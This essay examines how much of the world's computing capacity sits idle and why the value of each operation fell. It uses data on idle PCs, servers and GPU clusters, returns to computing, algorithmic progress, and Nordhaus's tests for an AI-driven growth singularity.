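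If people used the world's PCs in 2007 as lightly as these students did, the processors did only about 0.4% of the computing they could have done. This is within the range of 0.1% to 1% for home computers that Naik quotes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But classrooms aren't typical, and Domingues notes that computer games demand much more of a machine than office work does.

### Forgotten servers

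Some company servers sit completely idle. In *Our latest research on comatose servers*, Koomey (2015) reported on a study of 4,000 servers with Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis. About 30% were "comatose", meaning they had shown no sign of useful activity for six months or more. If that share held worldwide, there were about 10 million comatose servers.

The follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), added data from seven more facilities and lowered the estimate to about 25%. It also covered virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. About 30% of them were comatose, even though companies adopt them partly to make better use of hardware. The study counted a server as active if it showed signs of activity more than 5% of the time, so many of the active servers may also have done little work.

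Most companies couldn't identify their comatose servers, and many didn't know how many servers they had, so they did not choose this idleness. At the original facilities that stayed in the study, the comatose share fell from 34% to 8% within a year, after managers saw the evidence. Koomey blames management practices and incentives. A forgotten server can have negative value, because it probably lacks the latest security updates and gives attackers a way into the company's network.

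### From mainframes to AI data centers

Early mainframes were too expensive to leave idle. The weather forecasters' IBM 701 cost about $90 per hour of use. Operators ran programs in batches so that the computer did not have to wait for people, and companies without a computer bought time on someone else's. In the 1960s, time-sharing systems began to let many people use one machine at once.

AI chips are also expensive, but their owners have kept them much less busy than one might expect. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored 319 GPUs at a university for ten days in fall 2024 (*Plenty of Room in the Middle*, 2026). Ten times a second, they recorded the share of each chip's processing units that was active. The average was 29%, and half of all jobs averaged less than 5%.

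The same cluster had long queues. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. Each job had its GPUs to itself for as long as it ran, even if it used only a small part of them. Only about a fifth of users' time requests were within a factor of two of the actual running time, which made it harder to schedule other jobs.

A common monitoring tool would have hidden much of this, because it can report 100% utilization when only one of a chip's 108 processing units is working.

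Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at an academic AI cluster in February and March 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were active 61% of the time. For another 15% they had a program loaded but did almost nothing, often after a data transfer, and for the remaining 24% they had no program loaded. A chip could count as active at just over 5% of its capacity, so the 61% can't be compared with the 29% at the university.

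AI companies usually measure something else, called model FLOP utilization or MFU:

MFU = operations per second that the model's calculations require / the chip's peak operations per second

A chip can run a program all day and still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so an MFU of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the chips are switched off.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a review of large internal clusters at Nvidia, training runs averaged about 20% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) over two weeks. MFU is the share of the chips' peak computing speed used for the model's own calculations, and Pedersen and colleagues consider 35% to 50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU, and some of those figures were wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the reported figure was 54%,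 but the chips' own counters showed 26%.

xAI had a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 11% on roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called that figure appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting above 40%.

There is less evidence on companies that only use AI. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of the businesses running AI in production said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. The survey had only 102 respondents, who gave their own impressions. *Harvest* (2026) cites measurements from a major cloud provider, where GPUs running finished models used an average of 43% of their memory. The chips' arithmetic units may have been more or less busy than that.

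DeLong guesses that heavily used systems, such as busy data centers, make up 4% of the world's computing capacity and do 80% of the work. This would mean the world uses about 5% of its capacity if those systems run at full speed. If they ran at 30% of full speed and still did 80% of the work, the figure would be only about 1.5%.

### Why owners accept idle machines

People buy a computer for its speed at the moments when they need it. In Domingues's classrooms, an hour of use took about 3.5 minutes of full-speed processing. A machine half as fast would have needed seven minutes. If users had to wait the extra 3.5 minutes and their time was worth $30 an hour, the slower machine would waste $1.73 of their time per hour of use. The PC in the earlier user-cost example costs 25 cents an hour, so one at half the price would save 12.5 cents. Users can often do something else while the computer works,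 but even a tenth of the wait would cost more than that saving. It therefore makes sense to buy the faster PC, even though it sits idle 94% of the time.

Servers need spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly. If jobs arrive at random and a single machine handles them in turn, the standard formula from queueing theory is

average time to finish a job = average processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50% utilization, a job takes twice as long on average as it would on an idle machine. At 90% it takes ten times as long, and at 95% twenty times.

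AI services face the same choice between speed and high utilization. Lei and colleagues tried two ways of saving energy on chips that answer users' requests. One slowed the chips during pauses, and the other sent the work to fewer chips so the rest could stay idle longer. Both saved energy but made users wait substantially longer for answers.

Sharing machines reduces the need for spare capacity. Suppose 100 people each have a PC that is busy 2% of the time, with jobs arriving at random. A new job has a 2% chance of finding the PC busy. If the same people shared six machines of the same speed, those machines would be busy a third of the time, but a new job would have slightly less than a 2% chance of having to wait. This is one reason large data centers can use their hardware more fully than households do. In practice sharing helps less than this, because people tend to need computers at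 the same time of day.

Sending work to somebody else's idle PC is harder. The owner can switch it off at any moment, so the program has to save its progress regularly. Firewalls often prevent PCs from contacting each other directly, which rules out most calculations whose parts depend on one another. The owner also has to trust a stranger's program. Projects can't assume that the results they receive are correct, so they often run the same calculation on several PCs and compare the answers, which at least doubles the processing and electricity used.

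Idle chips can be hard to use even inside a data center. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters, which had plenty of idle GPUs. Many were on different machines, lacked the CPUs they needed, or were already reserved. For example, a job that needs eight closely connected GPUs can't run on eight single GPUs in different parts of the building.

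### Attempts to give away or sell spare capacity

Volunteer computing projects asked PC owners to donate their computers' idle time. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, used that time to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Folding@home simulates how proteins fold. Both kinds of work divide easily into pieces that need little communication with each other, so they avoid many of the problems that Domingues describes.

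In 2014, Folding@home could do 18 quadrillion operations a second on volunteers' computers, according to Naik, more than half as many as the world's fastest supercomputer. But this was at most about 0.01% of the world's computing capacity, by AI Impacts' estimate for the end of 2015. Most computer owners never joined, and many of those who did lost interest. By June 2007, about a million people had registered with projects that used BOINC, the software that grew out of SETI@home, but fewer than a third had been active in the previous month.

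When the COVID-19 pandemic began, so many people joined Folding@home that it passed a quintillion operations a second in March 2020. People who donated computing time to these projects were not responding to a market price, so the size of the projects is weak evidence of how valuable their research was.

Around 2000, several companies tried to make a business of buying spare capacity from PC owners and selling it to customers. One of them, Popular Power, closed in 2001. Another, United Devices, sold software that let organizations use the idle time on their own PCs without having to trust strangers.

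Cryptocurrency mining is a better test of the market value of spare processing. It needs little data, anyone can join, and the network checks the work and pays for it automatically. In 2019, Amazon rented out a processor for about 2.5 cents an hour, roughly 1/300 of the minimum wage. Cook thought a computer must be able to do something worth more than that, but the best example he found was mining, where one miner claimed a return of up to 50%, or about 30 cents of profit for a day of processor time.

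Cook suspected that even 30 cents was too high. He later added that hackers could no longer make money by secretly mining through other people's web browsers, mainly because of a change to the currency Monero. This kind of mining was unprofitable even though the hackers weren't paying for the processors or the electricity. Only custom mining hardware was profitable.

Cook's answer, as with the cancer center's spare PCs, is that the processor is no longer the bottleneck. One of his readers gave the example of a processor that works through 10 gigabytes of incoming data an hour, for which the data connection might cost about 100 times as much as the processor. Free processor time would hardly reduce the cost of that job.

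Competition also explains part of the puzzle. Miners share a network's limited reward roughly in proportion to the computing power they contribute, so when some of them buy specialized chips, an ordinary PC's share shrinks to almost nothing. More generally, if anyone could earn $5 a day by running a ready-made program on a rented processor, people would rent more processors until the rent rose or the earnings fell. The 30 cents is what the latest person to try a well-known idea could still earn, so it doesn't measure what a simulation was worth to Cook's colleagues at the cancer center.

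But competition doesn't explain why processors were so cheap to begin with. When a reader attributed the low price to supply and demand, Cook replied that the surprising part was how little demand there was, which he called "a huge breakdown of creativity".

### What idle capacity says about value

Spare operations on scattered PCs are worth very little. Most owners never found a use for them, researchers got as many as volunteers would donate, and in 2019 people who stole them had trouble making money from them.

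However, idleness does not explain why the value of an operation fell so far. Suppose computers were busy half the time around 1950 and only 0.5% of the time in 2005, about the largest drop the evidence allows. The number of operations people used would then have grown about 20 billion times, instead of the two trillion times in the earlier estimate. With the same 62-fold growth in spending, the value exponent β rises only from 0.15 to 0.17, and spending per operation used still falls by a factor of about 300 million.

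Concentrated AI hardware can be valuable even when its owner isn't using it. SpaceX now owns Colossus, the group of data centers that xAI built. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and a few weeks later about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX was not using this capacity, according to the same article. Google's contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and also includes ordinary processors and memory, according to The Next Web.

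Anthropic pays about $46,000 a year per GPU and Google about $100,000. Both amounts are more than the typical $30,000 purchase price of an H100, although the rent also covers electricity, buildings and other equipment, and some of the chips may be newer and more expensive. By contrast, the owner of an idle PC probably couldn't recover any of its user cost.

Anthropic and Google are renting whole blocks of connected chips for long periods. They could not do much with the pauses that Lei and colleagues measured, some of which lasted only about ten seconds. Better scheduling could put some of that time to use, but much of it is no easier to sell than a PC's idle time. The rents also reflect a shortage of AI chips in 2026, so they don't show what the same chips would earn if there were ten times as many.

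## Why extra operations were worth less

Idle machines account for only a small part of the fall in the value of an operation, so most of it must come from how people use operations. People computed the most valuable things first, and adding more computing to a task brought smaller gains each time. Computers also needed programmers, data and well-organized firms, none of which grew a trillionfold as computing did. And when operations became cheap, programmers used more of them to save their own time. New applications and better algorithms raised the value of an operation, but not enough to stop the decline.

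### The most valuable tasks came first

In *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022), Neil Thompson describes a supermarket that used a neural network to predict how much of each product it would sell. The predictions improved, but for many products the improvement was worth less than the computing cost of running the model.

Suppose the model costs such a store $1 a week to run for each product, and better predictions save $20 a week on each of 100 products that spoil quickly, $2 on each of 900 others, and 20 cents on each of the remaining 9,000. The store runs the model for only the first 1,000 products and saves $3,800 a week. If the cost falls to 10 cents, it pays to run the model for all 10,000. The store then uses ten times as much computing but saves only 47% more, or $5,600 a week.

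Users tend to run the tasks with the most value per operation first, so an important task may have to wait if it needs a lot of computing. For example, weather services would like global models with a resolution of one kilometer, but these would take about 2,000 times as much computing power as the services had around 2020. Millions of people had already bought computers to play games, which are less important but need far less computing.

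The ranking fails when nobody has thought of the best uses yet. A buyer in 1975 could rank only the tasks that people knew how to do on a computer, and some uses invented later were worth more per operation than the tasks computers were already running.

### Returns diminish within a task

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much extra computing helped in five fields. For each field they collected records of computing power and results, and fitted the equation

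performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing)

where b is the gain from ten times as much computing. To get the same gain again, a user has to multiply the computing by ten again. The last column of the table follows from their estimates.

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Data points | Computing needed for a given gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 2.6 times for 100 points |
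| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 2.5 times for 100 points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | About 1,000 times for 1°F |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 31 times for 10 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 1.7 times for 10 percentage points |

The ratings are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A program rated 242 points above its opponent should score about 80% against it.

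The average error of the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the estimated rate, cutting the error by another degree would take about 1,000 times as much computing, and cutting it by two degrees would take about a million times as much.

Much of the pattern arises because each further improvement on these problems multiplies the computation required. If each side has ten possible moves at every turn, a chess program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height produces eight times as many. The European forecasting center reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016. If their height had shrunk in proportion, the number of boxes would have grown about 13,000-fold.

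Computing power grew steadily in most of these fields, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements. Thompson and colleagues therefore rely partly on engineers' experiments. The weather agency, for instance, can test whether a computer twice as fast would improve forecasts by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours.

The estimate for protein folding is weak because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information about computing. The estimate for BP is even harder to interpret. It assumes that drilling success would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if computing had stayed the same, because the easiest oil was already gone. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which by this estimate would have added 228 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. The assumed decline offsets this gain, so a small error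 in one would greatly change the other.

Thompson and colleagues also express their results as exponents, which range from 0.02 for weather to 0.11 for BP, so doubling the computing improves the measured result by 1% to 8%. These exponents are not estimates of β, because the results are measured in units such as rating points rather than dollars. For example, adding 1,000 points to every chess player's rating would lower the chess exponent without changing how well anyone plays.

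The logarithmic equation does have an implication for spending, however. Suppose each unit of performance is worth v dollars a year, and a buyer adds computing until the last operation is worth only its price, p. The buyer then uses a quantity of computing C such that

p · C = v · b / ln(10)

The left-hand side is total spending, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the price. If one degree of accuracy were worth $1 billion a year, a weather service should spend about $145 million a year on computing, whether operations are expensive or almost free. The elasticity of demand is therefore exactly 1, and β is zero. This is close to the historical estimates of β, which are 0.15 before adjusting for the growing market and between zero and 0.08 afterward.

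Thompson and colleagues write that actual spending rose by orders of magnitude over long periods in all five fields, although they had enough cost data to track only chess and Go. In chess, hardware costs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then fell. The last few rating points that Deep Blue needed to win were probably worth more to IBM than hundreds of points had been to earlier chess programmers. Near a threshold such as beating the world champion, the value of extra computing can rise even though each operation adds less to performance.

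### Computing needs people, data and organization

In 1998, PCs could check spelling but were bad at checking grammar. Slater (1998), a columnist on microprocessors, thought they probably already had enough processing power for a useful writing assistant. In Slater's view, programmers did not understand the meaning of language well enough to write the software, so a faster processor would not have helped. Slater may have underestimated the computing required, since the language models that eventually did this job took enormous amounts of it to train.

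Economists call two inputs complements when each is more useful with more of the other. A standard production function for inputs that are poor substitutes is

Y = (C^((σ−1)/σ) + H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, C is computing, H is human work and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is one half, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (1/C + 1/H)

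This formula also describes an analyst who spends an hour preparing each calculation and studying its results, and waits while the computer runs it. C is the number of calculations the computer could run in 100 hours, and H is the number the analyst could handle in that time if the computer were instantaneous, which is 100. If the computer also takes an hour per calculation, they finish 50 calculations in 100 hours. The table shows what happens when only the computer gets faster. The last column assumes that every unit of computing earns what the final unit adds.

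| Computing (C) | Jobs finished | Extra jobs from one more unit of computing | Computing's total earnings, in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 0.0083 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 0.000098 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 0.000001 | 0.10 |

A thousand times as much computing doubles output and reduces the value of one more unit of computing about 250,000-fold. More computing alone can't raise output above 100 jobs, but a second analyst with an equally fast computer would double output again.

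Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a function of this type for the whole US economy, with many tasks instead of two inputs. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links". According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the idea draws on a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because one part failed. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times as productive.

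How much weak links matter depends on σ. Jones notes in his slides for Stanford GSB (2026) that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have only modest effects. With σ at one half and 20 equal links, output would rise 6.7-fold, which is more than modest, though tiny compared with 100 million. If the tasks could not substitute for each other at all, output would not rise.

In the analyst example, computing's share of output falls from a half to a tenth of a percent, but the same Stanford GSB slides show information technology's share of US output staying at roughly 3% to 4.5% since 1985. It held up because people kept finding new tasks for computers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had done only the tasks they were already doing in 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labor and capital don't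 explain. The figures are preliminary and cover all machines, not just computers. They also rest on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method Jones and Tonetti describe as "heroic".

Human attention is also scarce. A phone can now do about 1,000 times as many operations a second as a 1980s Cray-2 supercomputer, according to Hackaday, but the article's writer still draws circuits and 3D models much like those of the 1990s. One reader calculated that a picture as detailed as the eye can see, updated 300 times a second, would take about 5.8 trillion bits a second. Beyond that, sharper pictures would make no difference to a human viewer.

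Firms need time to build up the complements, which helps explain why Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study of large US firms found much higher returns on computers over five to seven years than over one. In research that Thompson and colleagues cite, each dollar spent on computer hardware is associated with about $10 of extra company value. Much of the other $9 probably reflects software, training and new ways of working.

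The delay also appears in national figures. Thompson mentions to Pethokoukis an estimate that information technology accounts for about a third of the growth in US labor productivity since the 1970s. But productivity growth did not pick up until the late 1990s, about four decades after American companies started buying computers. This was partly because reorganization was slow and partly because computers were too small a share of the economy before then to have much effect.

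Thompson's doctoral research found that productivity grew more slowly at many firms after processors' clock speeds stopped rising in 2004 and 2005. These firms apparently had the complements, such as software and data, that they needed to benefit from faster chips. Complements also stop limiting the value of extra computing if they grow as fast as computing does, or if computers become able to do the scarce tasks themselves.

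### Programmers spend operations to save time

In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. This became known as Wirth's law. He blamed rapid hardware progress, which hid the inefficiency of bloated programs, and customers who could not tell essential features from unnecessary ones.

It is an adage rather than a measured law, and plenty of programs did get faster. In 2001, one Hackaday reader waited ten minutes for a computer to rebuild all the software at work, and now waits about ten seconds. But programs can waste a lot of computing power.

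Charles Leiserson of MIT demonstrates this in a lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), by multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a rented Amazon server. The first version is a few lines of Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run. Each row below keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

| Change | Running time in seconds | Speedup from this change |
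|---|---|---|
| Simple program in Python | 21,042 | |
| Rewrite in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| Rewrite in C | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Read the numbers in the order they are stored | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Turn on automatic optimization | 55 | 3.3 times |
| Use all 18 processor cores | 3.0 | 18 times |
| Reuse numbers while they are in fast memory | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Process several numbers with each instruction | 0.39 | 3.3 times |

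The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. Every version does the same 137 billion useful operations, but the slow ones waste most of the server's capacity through overhead, memory delays and idle cores. Leiserson warns that most programs don't have this much room for improvement. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a more ordinary case, in which rewriting a company's recommendation program in C cut its running time from about a second to less than a hundredth of a second.

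Small inefficiencies also compound. Programmers often adapt existing software instead of writing something new, for example by using a program that recognizes thousands of spoken words to detect only "yes" and "no". MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* considers a case where each shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom program. Twenty layers of them would make the software only about 1.2% (0.8²⁰) as efficient as it could be.

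Leaving a program slow is often the right decision. Suppose the server in the lecture costs $1.60 an hour, so the Python version costs about $9.35 to run. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour needs two working days to make all the improvements, they cost $960. They pay for themselves only if somebody runs the program more than about 100 times. If computing gets ten times cheaper, the program has to run more than 1,000 times. (This leaves out the value of getting the answer in less than a second instead of six hours, which may matter more than the rent.)

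Leiserson therefore calls performance a currency, which programmers can use to buy things such as reliable code or software that is easier to change. Some of the benefit goes to people who could not have written an efficient program. Another Hackaday reader was annoyed by websites that load a huge photograph and shrink it to a small banner, but acknowledged that such carelessness lets more small businesses have a website.

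Programmers take more care over efficiency when the computing bill is large enough. Thompson tells MIT CSAIL that even small improvements in software can save Google and Amazon a lot of money, because their data centers are so large. Slower hardware progress has a similar effect, since programmers can no longer expect next year's chips to make up for slow code. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, the research paper behind the MIT article, predicts that better software will bring large gains, but that they will be uneven and harder to find over time.

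### New applications and better algorithms

Oil companies gained one of their most valuable uses of computing only after it became cheap enough. They look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to turn these recordings into a three-dimensional picture, so geologists worked with two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modeling had become practical by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that about 70% of wells succeed with it, compared with 30% to 35% without it.

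If a well on land costs $6.6 million, in the middle of the study's range, companies spend about $9.4 million on drilling for each successful well with three-dimensional modeling and about $20 million without it. Each of the four large oil companies in the study came to own a supercomputer more powerful than the one the US weather agency used for the whole country. A buyer ranking the uses of computers in 1975 would probably have put weather forecasting far ahead of oil exploration.

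The cycle between new applications and faster computers weakens when hardware improves more slowly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that people used to replace their PCs every four years but were waiting five or six years by 2016. Americans kept their smartphones for an average of 23 months in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

Better algorithms raise the value of operations by getting more out of each one. The gains are well measured in mixed-integer optimization, which finds the best combination of choices when some must be whole numbers, such as how many planes an airline should send to each city. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that the software for these problems became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on the same hardware. The hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, for a combined speedup of about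 450 billion times.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar trend on a set of 1,892 problems. The software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, making it nearly 700,000 times faster. The test stopped any program that ran too long, which made the older software look faster than it was, so the true gain was probably larger.

Algorithms have not improved like this for every problem. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarizes a survey of 113 computing problems by Sherry and Thompson. Algorithms for 30% to 43% of the problems improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law, but algorithms for about half hardly improved. Later research found that around half of the problems already had algorithms whose running time on large inputs can be improved by at most a constant factor.

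A faster algorithm increases the supply of useful computing, so the value of an extra operation rises by less than the speedup, if it rises at all. With a constant elasticity of demand, an algorithm that does the same work with 1/a as many operations multiplies the marginal value of an operation by a^β. If β is 0.15, an algorithm 780,000 times faster makes an extra operation worth about eight times as much. If demand is inelastic, β is negative and the better algorithm makes an extra operation worth less. An airline that used to wait nine days for a schedule and now gets it in one second has little reason to buy a faster computer unless it finds new problems to solve.

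### Which mechanisms depend on people

A company with no employees would still run its most profitable calculations first. Returns in chess and weather forecasting would also diminish without human direction, because the number of positions or grid boxes grows just as fast whoever sets up the problem. The value of an operation should therefore fall when anyone keeps adding computing to a fixed set of tasks.

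The shortage of complements depends much more on people. If machines could also do the analyst's part of the job, C and H could grow together, and doubling both would double output. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly on this point. It predicts that weak links will hold back growth less than Jones expects, because AI may be able to do a wider range of tasks. Other complements, such as laboratory equipment and data that takes years to collect, could still be scarce.

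Software is wasteful because programmers' wages make it expensive to optimize. If optimizing a program cost $1 instead of $960, it would be worth doing even for a program that runs only once. The same computers would then do more useful work. But as with better algorithms, an extra operation would become more valuable only if demand were elastic.

We can't tell from the historical β how much of the decline came from needing people. Logarithmic returns alone would give a β of zero, even with unlimited programmers and data. In the analyst example, where people are the bottleneck, β approaches −1 as computing grows, but new tasks for computers could raise it to the historical 0.15. If the decline came mainly from low returns within each task, it would be much the same for machines that need no human direction, unless they also found valuable new tasks.

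## Whether the history is a fair guide to AI compute

Some forecasts of very fast economic growth depend on a loop in which AI systems earn money, their owners spend it on chips, and the chips run more AI systems. How far the loop can go depends on β. Doubling compute adds about 12% to its total value if β is 0.17, the higher of the two historical estimates. It adds 41% if β is one half and 100% if β is 1. The history of computing suggests a gain near 12%, and that of human labor one closer to 100%. A forecaster has to decide which history is the better guide to AI compute.

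### What reinvestment adds

Suppose chip prices stay the same and owners always spend a fixed share of their revenue on chips. If something raises revenue by 1%, they can eventually afford 1% more compute. That raises revenue by another β%, which pays for another β% more compute, and so on. The total rise in revenue, in percent, is

1 + β + β² + β³ + ... = 1 / (1 − β)

which is 1.2% when β is 0.17 and 2% when β is one half. In both cases the loop fades out. When β is 1 the sum has no limit, and revenue keeps growing as long as owners buy chips faster than the old ones wear out.

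Chips also get cheaper, so compute would grow even with a fixed yearly budget. If the price of an operation falls at a logarithmic rate g, the compute stock bought with that budget eventually grows at rate g, and revenue grows at β · g. If the budget is instead a fixed share of revenue, the budget grows too, and revenue grows at β · g / (1 − β). The table uses the 49% yearly improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar from the second section, which makes g about 0.40.

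| β | Value added by one doubling of compute | Yearly revenue growth, fixed chip budget | Yearly revenue growth, fixed share of revenue spent on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 12% | 7% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 22% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 49% | Keeps accelerating |

If β is 0.17, cheaper chips would have produced almost all of the growth without reinvestment, but if β is 0.5, reinvestment more than doubles the growth rate. So the fact that AI revenue and AI compute are rising together isn't enough to conclude that reinvestment is driving the growth.

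Bigger budgets explain most of the recent growth in compute at the largest companies. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold each year. More efficient hardware accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.3. But OpenAI raised much of the money from investors, so this growth reflects what they expected AI to earn and doesn't show that AI revenue was already funding the expansion. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps, checking the returns on each round before they pay for the next. Larger projects take longer to finish, which lengthens each round.

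### The case for using the history of computing

Between about 1950 and 2005, Americans' computing power grew by a factor of two trillion, and β was about 0.15. People invented spreadsheets, video games and the web during those decades, so the historical β already includes the effect of new uses. The prospect of new uses for AI therefore isn't enough reason by itself to expect a much higher β.

Consumer spending shows a similar pattern. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the price of information equipment fell by 21.1% a year relative to other consumer goods, while the equipment's share of spending rose by 4.7% a year. The quantity people bought therefore grew about 25.8% a year faster than the rest of their consumption. Dividing 4.7 by 25.8 gives a β of 0.18.

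People have also predicted for decades that computers would soon do human work. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that people of his time would see computers able to do "anything a man can do". He expected only a modest effect on productivity, and was right about that for the next fifty years. Later writers, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, extrapolated the trend in computing costs to predict when machines would match the brain. Nordhaus puts the brain's capacity at around 10¹⁸ operations a second. Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulates proteins, passed that figure in March 2020 without becoming able to do human work in general.

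The best argument for taking the history seriously is probably that early computers replaced workers. "Computer" was once a job, and ENIAC did 20 hours of that job in 30 seconds. Two ENIACs could do the work of twice as many human computers as one, but someone in 1946 who concluded from this that returns to computing would resemble returns to labor would have been wrong. The value of an operation collapsed because nobody needed a trillion times as much arithmetic.

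### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as a point at which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply, with a threshold of 20% growth a year. He circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in 2021. In his main model, the economy produces one kind of output from labor and information capital, and whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ.

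If σ is above 1, firms switch to the cheaper input enough that information capital takes a growing share of income. Since the economy produces information capital, growth then speeds up without limit. If σ is below 1, information capital's share shrinks, and growth slows to the pace set by labor. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth stays ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

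The model makes six predictions, which Nordhaus compared with US data.

| Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster, relative to wages | Fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990 and by 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
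| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew more slowly than output in every period | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software's share rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but that of computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Rose by 2.6% a year in 1990–2000 and by 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the positive results imply that a takeoff in growth is many decades away. Capital's share of income would not reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in the simulation, until around 2100, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. A separate test of consumer spending was also negative, since people did not shift their budgets toward the goods whose prices fell fastest.

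*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, said Nordhaus's paper set a good standard but noted that other models of a singularity were possible. One commenter doubted that the past pace of progress in computing would last, and thought the value of a calculation might at some point start to fall by half or more every year, unless faster computing led to better ways of using materials and energy. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Nordhaus's tests as some evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that he had only a small amount of fairly short-term data and a "much more opinionated model" than alternatives that extrapolate the growth of world output.

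The model also shows that a low β need not stay low. While information capital is a small part of the economy, β is 1 − 1/σ. Nordhaus's σ of 1.25 therefore gives a β of 0.2, exactly Shulman's figure for the history of the computer industry, and yet the simulation ends in a singularity. As compute's share of total income grows, the exponent for its earnings rises with it:

β = 0.2 + 0.8 × compute's share of income

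Information technology's share of US income was about 4% in 2013, which would make β 0.23. At a share of 50%, β would be 0.6. Raising the share from 4% to 50% would take about eight million times as much compute, or 40 years of growth at 49% a year. If the stock of compute tripled every year, as the world's AI compute did in 2025, it would take about 14 years.

If σ is below 1, the share instead falls as compute grows, and so does β. One range of estimates of σ for capital and labor in the United States is 0.45 to 0.87, which favors this pessimistic case. But those estimates describe machines that could do only some of the work, and the elasticities of demand for computing in earlier sections fall on both sides of 1. The historical β is therefore a weaker guide to the distant future than its long record suggests, because a small difference in σ determines whether β eventually rises or falls.

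### The tests since the AI boom

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks 12 signs of an economic transformation and found "no decisive evidence" of one in July 2026. It kept three of the six indicators in the published version of Nordhaus's paper: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether a transformation would raise or lower it. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but if machines eventually ran production by themselves, each unit of capital could produce more and the ratio would fall. His negative result for this ratio, one of four negative results, may therefore mean very little.

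| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
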